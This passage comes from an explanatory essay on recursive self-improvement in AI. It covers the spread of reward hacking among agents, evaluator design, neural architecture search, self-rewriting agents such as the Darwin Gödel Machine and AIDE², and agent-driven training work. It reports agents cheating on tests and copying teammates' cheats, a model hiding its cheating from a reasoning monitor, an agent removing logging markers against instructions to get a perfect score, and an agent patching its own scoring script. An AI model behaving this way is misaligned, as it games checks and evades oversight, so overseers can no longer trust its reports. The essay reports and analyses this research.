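AI companies increasingly run many agents that build on one another's work, so a cheat can also spread before any new training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

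When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether each was accepted. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, about accepting code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

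Catching cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 cheated as well. The record still contained working code that passed a test they couldn't pass honestly. Approval also had an effect, since agents copied an identical cheat less often when they saw a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance.

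The habit of cheating could carry over to other work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was only slightly higher than with an empty record, at 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, every agent followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

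These rates are probably far higher than in normal work, because Vaid's tasks left no honest way to pass and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So cheating is not inevitable for a capable model, but the study doesn't establish why Opus behaved differently. It also leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a training set.

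### Better checks

Hiding the tests is the simplest remedy, but it solves only part of the problem. It prevents an agent from tailoring code to the tests, so a hidden test for 2004 would catch the function that lists two years. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. However, SWE-bench Verified already hides its tests, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed them. Hidden tests still omit the cases their author forgot, and a test that requires an unmentioned function name is more unfair when the agent can't see it.

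Developers can also put the evaluator where the agent cannot reach it. In Gui's experiment, the sandbox held and the searches found no answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of HarnessOpt-Bench, where an agent edits its scaffold using feedback from one set of tasks, and a separate system scores the result on hidden tasks. This makes it much harder to raise a score by tampering, though the score's reliability still depends on the quality of the tests.

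Written criteria, or rubrics, can cover more of what a maintainer wants than tests can. FrontierCode checks its rubrics by writing a lazy, wrong solution to see whether it passes, then an unusual but valid one to see whether it is rejected. The benchmark also runs the tests the agent wrote on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

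The time required is a serious limit. At 40 hours each, rubrics for 50,000 tasks, about as many as SWE-smith generated automatically, would take some 1,000 working years. Rubrics of this quality are much more practical for a company to produce for a benchmark of 150 tasks than for training.

Model reviewers are cheaper, but the evidence on them is mixed. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but those cheats were fairly easy to recognise in the code. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The agents identified insufficient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. It seems to be harder to notice what a test leaves out than to recognise code that cheats on it.

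Using a reviewer's verdict as a training signal can also teach a model to satisfy the reviewer without doing the task properly. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Developers may therefore need to keep some of their best checks out of training, even though training on them would raise scores.

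### Is the gap closing?

A more ambitious reply is that skill learned on checkable work will transfer to other work, so good checks needn't cover everything. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests that training on code, games and other simulated settings could produce skills that carry over to areas where data is harder to collect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is more sceptical of rapid progress, agrees that such transfer is what to watch for.

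Narayanan has since argued that the evidence points the other way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

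That result is good evidence of a gap, but a single round of evaluation cannot show whether the gap is growing. In METR's study of maintainers, benchmark scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, which would mean the gap is widening. METR considers this finding weak. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are compatible with a gap that is growing, stable or shrinking.

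Other results show progress on work that is harder to check. One is the recent improvement, mentioned earlier, in designing evaluations for METR's research. Another comes from FrontierCode 2.0, where agents have to infer many of the requirements. Its stricter grading lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The strongest models therefore seem to be better at working out what a maintainer wants, not only at following detailed instructions. These results don't show whether they learned this from checkable tasks or from training on human judgements.

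The two sides disagree less than the word "chasm" suggests, because open-ended performance can improve while checkable performance improves faster. For premise 1, the quality of an agent's code matters more than how far it lags behind the agent's test performance, since an agent that writes acceptable code is useful even if it is much better at passing tests. The best score under strict grading, 49.1%, supports a moderate version of the premise, in which AI can already do much of software engineering to a maintainer's standard, but a company that accepted everything that passed its tests would also accept a good deal of bad code.

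## Neural architecture search as a precedent

Premise 2 is that the work AI takes over includes the code and training pipelines of AI systems themselves. Researchers automated part of that work years before language models could program. In neural architecture search, a program searches for the structure of a neural network, which people would otherwise design. The method found good networks but did not lead to recursive self-improvement. Whether coding agents can go further depends partly on what limited this method.

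### A network that designs networks

The structure of a network, called its architecture, consists of its layers, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a string of symbols can describe all of this, so one network can learn to write descriptions of others. They called the writing network the controller. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that a network has to sort into ten classes. The search repeats four steps:

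1. The controller writes a description, one choice at a time. Each layer contains filters, small grids of numbers that the network slides across the image to detect patterns. The controller picks their height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), how many there are (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into this one.
2. A program builds the network and trains it from scratch, going through 45,000 photographs 50 times.
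3. The program tests the network on 5,000 other photographs. The controller's reward is the share of correct answers, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences among good networks, so the gap between 90% and 95% grows from 0.05 to about 0.13.
4. The program makes the controller's choices more likely if the reward beats a running average of earlier results, and less likely if it falls short.

This is the same kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for coding agents, except that the reward depends on accuracy on photographs instead of unit tests. The controller chooses from 64 combinations of filter settings for each layer, so a 15-layer network has more than 10²⁷ possible designs before counting the connections. The search tried 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the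 search took two weeks, which would be about 30 years on one GPU.

The controller's best network misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which made the network about five times as large and lowered the error to 3.65%. The best comparable human design, a version of DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%. Another DenseNet reached 3.46% with a technique that Zoph and Le had not used. The search therefore roughly matched the best human work after Zoph and Le enlarged the network it had found.

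### Cutting the cost

Most of the computing power went into training networks that the search then discarded. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this waste by treating every candidate as part of one large network. Candidates that apply the same filter at the same place share its trained parameters. The method, ENAS, alternates between training the shared parameters on designs that the controller picks and training the controller on how well its designs score. Only the winning design gets its own full training run. ENAS found a network with 2.89% error in less than 16 hours on one GPU, using over a thousand times fewer GPU-hours than the standard method.

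Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without a controller. Normally a search has to choose one operation for each connection in the network, such as a small filter or a large one. DARTS instead computes all the operations on the menu and blends their outputs:

output = Σ *p*ₒ · *o*(*x*), where *p*ₒ = exp(*α*ₒ) / Σ exp(*α*)

Here *x* is the input, *o* is an operation, and *α*ₒ is an adjustable number that sets the operation's share *p*ₒ of the blend. Because a small change in *α*ₒ causes a small change in the network's error, DARTS can calculate which way to move every *α* at once, as ordinary training does for the parameters. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares. The search takes a few GPU-days.

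Both shortcuts replace a candidate's real performance with an estimate that takes less compute. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing parameters prevents any single design from performing at its best, so the estimates can favour a worse design.

### How well random search did

Random search draws designs from the same set of options but learns nothing from their scores. It's a useful control because a more complex method is worth using only if it does better. Earlier comparisons had tested very few random designs. The ENAS paper used one, and the DARTS paper used 24 for image classification.

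Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a similar amount of compute to DARTS and the same kinds of shortcut. In one version, the program trained each random design briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this until few were left. This let it try more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. In the other version, it trained a set of shared parameters on random designs and used them to rank thousands more. The table compares both versions with DARTS, ENAS and two earlier searches that used much more compute, NASNet and AmoebaNet.

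| Method | Cost in GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (controller) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS (controller, shared parameters) | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search, early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared parameters | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The ENAS row reports the best result of a single search, while the other rows report average errors. DARTS did slightly better than random search on photographs. A language task measured how uncertain a model was about the next word, so lower scores are better. Random search with shared parameters scored 55.5 and DARTS scored 55.7, but a second run of the same random search scored 56.5, so luck mattered more than the choice between the two methods. A human-designed model scored 54.4, though it had an extra component that would probably have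 helped the designs found by search too.

Luck also affected which designs were selected. When Li and Talwalkar tracked four DARTS designs during training, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the training images ranked last after 600. Other researchers could not easily check for such effects. Of 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018, none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

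If randomly chosen designs do nearly as well as those chosen by a search algorithm, much of the quality must come from the available options and the training method, both of which people designed. In the DARTS experiments on photographs, the search filled in only two small building blocks. People had already decided to stack 20 of these blocks and had chosen the eight operations that could go inside them. The best of the 24 random designs in the DARTS paper had an error of 3.29%, compared with 3.46% for the stronger DenseNet, and used about an eighth as many parameters. Part of that difference comes from newer training techniques, which people had also invented.

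Zoph and Le's controller beat the random search they ran as a control, which is evidence that it learned something. Li and Talwalkar's result implies that this advantage is small once random search can also evaluate designs with little compute, at least in search spaces as carefully chosen as these.

### Searching without a menu

In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google widened the search with AutoML-Zero, which looked for whole learning algorithms. Its candidates were short programs, built from basic mathematical operations, that set up a model, made predictions and learned from errors. The search started from empty programs, made random edits and favoured the versions that scored best. On small image tasks, it found a simple neural network that learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters to reduce errors.

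That is impressive for a search that began with nothing, but researchers had already used the resulting method for decades. Random edits to a program nearly always make it worse, so a search with this much freedom uses most of its computing power on programs that don't work. A search limited to a small set of options avoids this problem only because people have already done much of the design.

Meanwhile, people designed the most important architecture of the period, the Transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. A group working mainly at Google published it in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets a network weigh all the earlier words in a text when it processes the next one. Zoph and Le's list of operations did not include attention, so their controller could not have used it however long it ran.

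### What carries over to coding agents

A coding agent that improves a training program is in a similar position to Zoph and Le's controller. It proposes a change, a program scores the result automatically, and each score takes a lot of compute because it requires training a model. The problems of architecture search therefore carry over. Tests that use less compute can rank ideas wrongly, and the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. A system can also appear to be doing research when most of its success comes from the starting point people gave it.

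The most important difference is that a better coding model can take over the agent's job, whereas the network produced by Zoph and Le's search could only classify photographs. Having that network would not have made a second search any faster, so the gains did not compound. The controller did improve during the search, but only at choosing from one fixed set of options.

An agent that writes code can also write operations that nobody has listed, as AutoML-Zero could in principle. Unlike AutoML-Zero, it has learned from a great deal of human code and research, so a much larger share of its proposals work. It also gets more information from each experiment, because it can read the error messages and work out why an idea failed, whereas the controller received only a single number for each network.

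Models can gain fairly general skills from such searches. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned from attempts to write and improve machine-learning programs for 5,758 tasks. Its developers then tested the original and trained models, using the same search program, on competition tasks that they had kept out of training. The average share of medal-winning results rose from 39.4% to 60.6%. On a separate set of scientific tasks, the share of solutions that matched the best published result rose from 50% to 70%.

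So the proposer itself improved on tasks it had not practised. The developers call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but not the full loop.

### Language models as architects

Language models have now searched for architectures themselves, which is a more direct test of the analogy. Much of this work concerns linear attention, which replaces the Transformer's central operation with one that needs less computation. In a standard Transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention, because the network compares every word with all the earlier ones. Linear attention summarises the earlier words in a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles, but it is hard to decide what to keep in that memory.

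*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for new neural architectures. One language-model agent proposes a design and writes its code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the results for the next round. The system started from DeltaNet, a human design, and drew on a library of about 150 ideas from about 100 research papers. It ran 1,773 experiments on very small models and retested about 150 designs on larger ones. The paper counts 105 of these as state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, describes the 105 only as designs that surpassed DeltaNet.

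The researchers then trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters. On average over 14 benchmarks, the best scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. When the paper first appeared, under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, some readers suspected that the winning designs had scored well by chance.

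Retesting at larger sizes partly answers that criticism, but the paper's own data give reasons for caution:

- The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. One of the five scored below Mamba2 overall.
- Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, even though its designers meant it as an improvement. Differences of about half a point may therefore mean little.
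- All five designs needed at least 40% more memory than DeltaNet and took 21% to 48% longer to train on the same data. With the extra time, DeltaNet could have trained on more data and might have closed some of the gap.

The system also depended heavily on human ideas. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the components of each design, it attributed 51.7% to the library of papers, 38.2% to lessons from the system's own experiments, and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, original ideas accounted for only 6.6%. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialised field, and human researchers also build mostly on earlier work. In a later test, an AI-made library did about as well as the human-made one, so AI can do the reading too, although people wrote most of the literature.

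In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) corrected the most obvious flaw in the comparison by giving every design the same computing power, so slower designs trained on less data. They ran 16 agents on GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. In 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 designs that worked well enough to train and test. Zoph and Le needed 12,800 designs, although the tasks and starting points differ.

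The winner, CFDN, adds a second, simpler memory to the network's main one. One agent proposed the addition and others refined it. A later version changed the order in which the two memories learn from an error, which improved text prediction but harmed reasoning and retrieval. Another agent saw this trade-off in the detailed results, reversed the order and arrived at CFDN. Judged by its score alone, the earlier change would have been a failure.

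At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN beat three recent human designs in every category of test, but its advantage in retrieval was smaller on the full tests than on the quick check that guided the search. On the quick check, it scored 50.0%, compared with 28.9% for the human design it started from. On the full tests, the scores were 29.8% and 25.8%, and for the larger models they were 67.3% and 66.9%. The quick check used a different scoring method, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone relying on it alone would have greatly overestimated CFDN's advantage.

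Liu and colleagues also tested how much the team's organisation mattered. Removing the agents' different backgrounds or their private memories roughly halved the best score. When the agents took turns, instead of the system favouring those with recent successes, the best score was about three quarters of the original. These comparisons rest on single runs, and Li and Talwalkar's experience suggests that repeated runs could give quite different results.

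People still set the limits of this search. They chose the starting design, fixed the size of the network and allowed changes only to the part that handles memory. They also chose the tests. When the agents optimised only for text prediction, they found a design that was much better on one text benchmark but worse at reasoning and retrieval.

### How much the precedent counts

This history gives sceptics good reason to doubt reports of automated discovery. Architecture search seemed more powerful than it was until researchers ran a proper control, and its search spaces already contained much of the human insight it seemed to replace. Both recent searches also started from strong human designs and improved them modestly, and none of the searches produced an advance comparable to the Transformer.

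Neural architecture search is much weaker evidence against a self-reinforcing loop, because it never had one. Coding agents do the kind of work that goes into building their successors, so we can infer little about them from architecture search's failure to take off.

The precedent supports premise 2. Machines could do a narrow part of AI design in 2016, and language models can now do a wider part with far fewer attempts. But the recent searches, like the earlier ones, did not improve the system doing the searching, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters cannot replace GPT-6 Astra as a researcher. For the gains to compound, a developer would have to confirm that a design found this way still helps at frontier scale, build it into a new model, and find that the new model is better at searching for the next design.

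## Agents that rewrite their own code

The architecture searches improved small networks but not the agents doing the searching. A coding agent can try to improve itself by editing its own scaffold, the program around the model, which doesn't require training a new model. Small changes to the scaffold can matter a lot. For example, if the model can edit a file only by rewriting all of it, one mistake can break code unrelated to the task. Adding a tool that replaces a single line makes this much less likely without changing the model.

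In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Eric Zelikman and colleagues made an early attempt to have a program rewrite its own code. They wrote a short program, the improver, that prompted a language model for better versions of any program it received and returned the one that scored best. Then they gave the improver its own code as input. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers found better solutions to test problems than the original did, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse.

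### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, edits a complete coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
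2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. The system tests the most promising agents on a further 140.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

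Over 80 rounds of changes to its own code, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%, about level with the best open-source agent designed by people. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It made changes that a human engineer might make, such as writing tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a specific piece of text, and having the agent make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Part of the rise may come from the extra computing power that several attempts use.

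Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, even after it had produced better agents, scores rose early and soon levelled off. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, one bad change held back every later agent. The full system could recover from such setbacks. In the line of descent that led to its best agent, a child scored lower than its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56.

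The improvements carried over to models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. Transfer between benchmarks was less consistent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 4.5 percentage points higher than the original on SWE-bench.

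One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. That is expensive, since a good engineer might have suggested the same features in an afternoon, but the engineer would still have had to find out which ones worked.

The system also cheated on a check in a side experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop the model from inventing the output of tools it had never run. The check relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever it used a tool. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one agent removed the code that logged them and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

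### Editing the improvement procedure

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for turning test logs into a proposal and its rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither. The design also assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at modifying itself. That assumption is reasonable for coding, because modifying an agent is a coding task, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at rewriting its own program.

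Later systems change different parts of this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good parent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-agent skips the separate search and rewrites its tools while working on a task.

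*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough change. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including its own code. The system keeps the archive, and in the main experiments people still fixed the rule for picking parents. Over the runs, the meta agents added to their own code a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

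Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on tasks other than coding, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median score on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, and an unadapted one scored zero. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant. The starting score of zero is misleading because the first agent answered in the wrong format, and part of the rise came from fixing that.

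Another task was to write the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking, and the final test was to write one that got the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always produced rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced rewards that taught it only to stand tall.

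### Eight days of AIDE²

On 14 July 2026, Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, announced "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement" (quoted in MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). In September, Weco's researchers published *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It is the full account of the July experiment, not of a new one. The run length, models, number of steps and numbering of the best agents all match the announcement as summarised in Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). The paper also covers two repeat runs and tests with stronger models.

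AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measurable goal, and keeps editing the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving programming-contest problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent sees a public score for each attempt, but the outer loop grades it on private data that the inner agent never sees. A rewrite is kept only if its average private score beats the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't score higher by spending more, as it might have in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

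The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues started the inner loop with AIDE₀, a stripped-down version of an agent the company had published earlier. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven were kept, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco sells, which its staff had tuned for two years. The repeat runs kept two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public scores, so hiding the private data affected which rewrites were kept.

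The original version, AIDE₀, always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so nearly all its work descended from one early draft. The final version, AIDE₈₅, divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have done well but gives some preference to those it has seldom tried, and every five steps it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also replaces the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary, which made its prompts between seven and about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for new attempts. AIDE₈₅ also has a rule against picking lucky high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it, they found that it had never changed a choice.

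They then compared four agents on benchmarks not used in the run. Higher is better on every benchmark, and the ranges are standard errors.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
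| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Tuned by people | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The gains over AIDE₀ are solid, but the lead over Weco's human-tuned agent is less certain. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, AIDE₈₅ is ahead of that agent by about one standard error or less. Its lead is clearest on ALE-Bench, but Weco's agent is a weak comparison there because two years of tuning had left it no better than AIDE₀. The weather result is striking because the run had included nothing like it and both evolved agents found the same group of changes in every attempt. However, the result comes from a single task with three attempts per agent.

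The comparison of "eight days against two years" also omits that the outer agent, which wrote all the rewrites, was the human-tuned agent itself. Both results therefore depended on people's two years of work.

To look for cheating, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI training. An agent could see only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then ran the kernel in a real training program and counted the case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 32% for AIDE₈₅ and 39% for the human-tuned agent. According to Noqta, the July figures were 63%, 34% and 42%. The September test had 38 cases, so the difference between AIDE₈₅ and the human-tuned agent is three cases. The count also includes kernels that simply failed to work in a new setting,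 so it doesn't measure how often agents exploited the test.

AIDE₈₅ also changed how one task was scored. The task's scoring script failed every test case whenever a single one failed, and the new agent included a patch that stopped this. The patch fixed a real flaw, but it means the agent's code could affect its own scoring, and some of the rise in its grade may come from the patch instead of better research. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence.

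### A test of recursion

Srikanth and colleagues call their loop recursive because each surviving rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. Their eight-day run was a very good automated search, but the agents being improved never made the improvements, and the system that made them did not change. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) calls self-improvement "non-recursive" when the improvement procedure stays fixed, so the run was not recursive by that standard.

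An exact test needs to measure how well an agent improves agents. Give it a starting agent *x* and a budget *B*, and let

gain(*a*) = score of the best agent that *a* produces from *x* within *B* − score of *x*

The process is recursive if a descendant has a larger average gain than its ancestor when both try to improve the same agent *x* with the same budget *B*. The starting agent has to be the same because improvements get harder to find as an agent gets better. If an ancestor raises one agent's score from 20% to 30%, and its descendant raises a better agent's score from 50% to 55%, the descendant may still be the better improver despite its smaller gain. The budget has to be the same because an agent with twice the budget can try twice as many ideas.

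The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes a partial version of this test. Progress stalled sooner when only the original agent made changes than when its descendants made them, which suggests that the descendants were better at modifying code. The two setups ran for the same number of rounds but may not have cost the same.

*Hyperagents* measures the gain directly. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on the paper-review and robotics tasks, held them fixed, and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better grader of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was zero for both the original meta agents and agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. The evolved hyperagents produced much better graders, and a further comparison showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it.

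That is the best evidence so far that a system has become better at improving, but the test had two weaknesses. It limited every run to the same number of rounds but not the same cost, and the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An improver that never corrected the format would score zero whatever else it could do, which exaggerates the difference. The failure of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents is also compatible with that system's earlier success, because these agents had developed on tasks other than coding.

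Weco's version, the "ignition test", comes closest to a comparison at equal cost. Starting from AIDE₄₇, it compared two outer agents: AIDE₄₇ itself and the human-tuned agent that had produced it. Both had 50 steps and the same budget for evaluating each candidate, and evaluation accounts for most of the cost. Over three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent. That would be a gain in efficiency if it held up, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

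No study has yet shown a better improver at equal cost. Qingsong Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026) similarly finds that some systems in the wider literature have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### The ceiling set by a fixed model

Both sides of the ignition test ended close to 0.778, the best grade in the original run. This may be because no scaffold can get Gemini 3 Flash much above that grade on those tasks. If so, a better improver's only advantage would be reaching that grade sooner, as AIDE₄₇ may have done.

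A scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has by giving it better tools, letting it retry, and stopping it from losing track of its work. It is much less able to supply an idea that the model would never produce. If the best possible scaffold would let a model solve 60% of a set of tasks, the gains from rewriting must shrink as the score approaches 60%. The model also writes each new version of the scaffold, so its weaknesses limit the search for a better scaffold as well as its performance with the one it finds. For example, GPT-3.5 failed to improve the Self-Taught Optimizer.

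Nobody knows how well a given model can perform with the best scaffold, and the limit can be higher than its current scores suggest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold, moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought no benefit, with scores of 20% and 19%. In the evolved scaffold, the same change raised the score from 50% to 59.5%, so the newer model had abilities that the original scaffold could not bring out.

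Srikanth and colleagues found something similar on ALE-Bench with a budget of $20 per attempt. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in AIDE₈₅, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in AIDE₀. Some of this gap may come from a defect in AIDE₀, whose growing prompts exceeded the model's length limit in 48 of the runs in this experiment and ended them early. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds, so a better scaffold may add little to a strong model.

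Even when rewriting an agent's code no longer improves its performance, it can still make the agent cheaper to run. Han (2026) reports in *SoL-Pi* that automated research loops found four changes to a coding agent's scaffold that cut its cost by about a third, with similar performance on 51 tasks. A company could spend the savings on more experiments.

The evaluator can also limit how far agents improve. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving agents tend to progress for a while and then level off at a point that depends on the quality of both the system and the measurement. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore changes the evaluator along with the agents, but progress is harder to verify without a fixed evaluator.

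Overcoming the limits set by the model requires a better model. People can supply one, as Zhang and colleagues did when they swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but then the improvement comes from outside the self-improvement loop. A scaffold is a general program, so in principle an agent could write code that trains a replacement for the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues proposed this as a next step but did not attempt it because of the computing power required.

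*ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for scientific work that alternates between improving the scaffold while the model stays fixed and training the model on experience gathered with the better scaffold. The trained model may then make new changes to the scaffold worthwhile. The evidence consists of case studies, so it is too early to say whether alternating improves the system more than either kind of change would alone.

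## Agents that improve the training of models

An agent that rewrites its scaffold is still limited by its model, and a better model has to be trained. Agents now contribute to model training by speeding up the code that runs on the processors, changing how models learn, preparing data and practice tasks, and diagnosing failed runs.

OpenAI tests its models on several of these jobs and combines the results in an "RSI Index", which *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced in July. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model OpenAI launched that month, with GPT-5.5.

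| Test | The agent's task | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correct output and speed | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality sooner | Share of training time saved | 2.65% | 9.69% |
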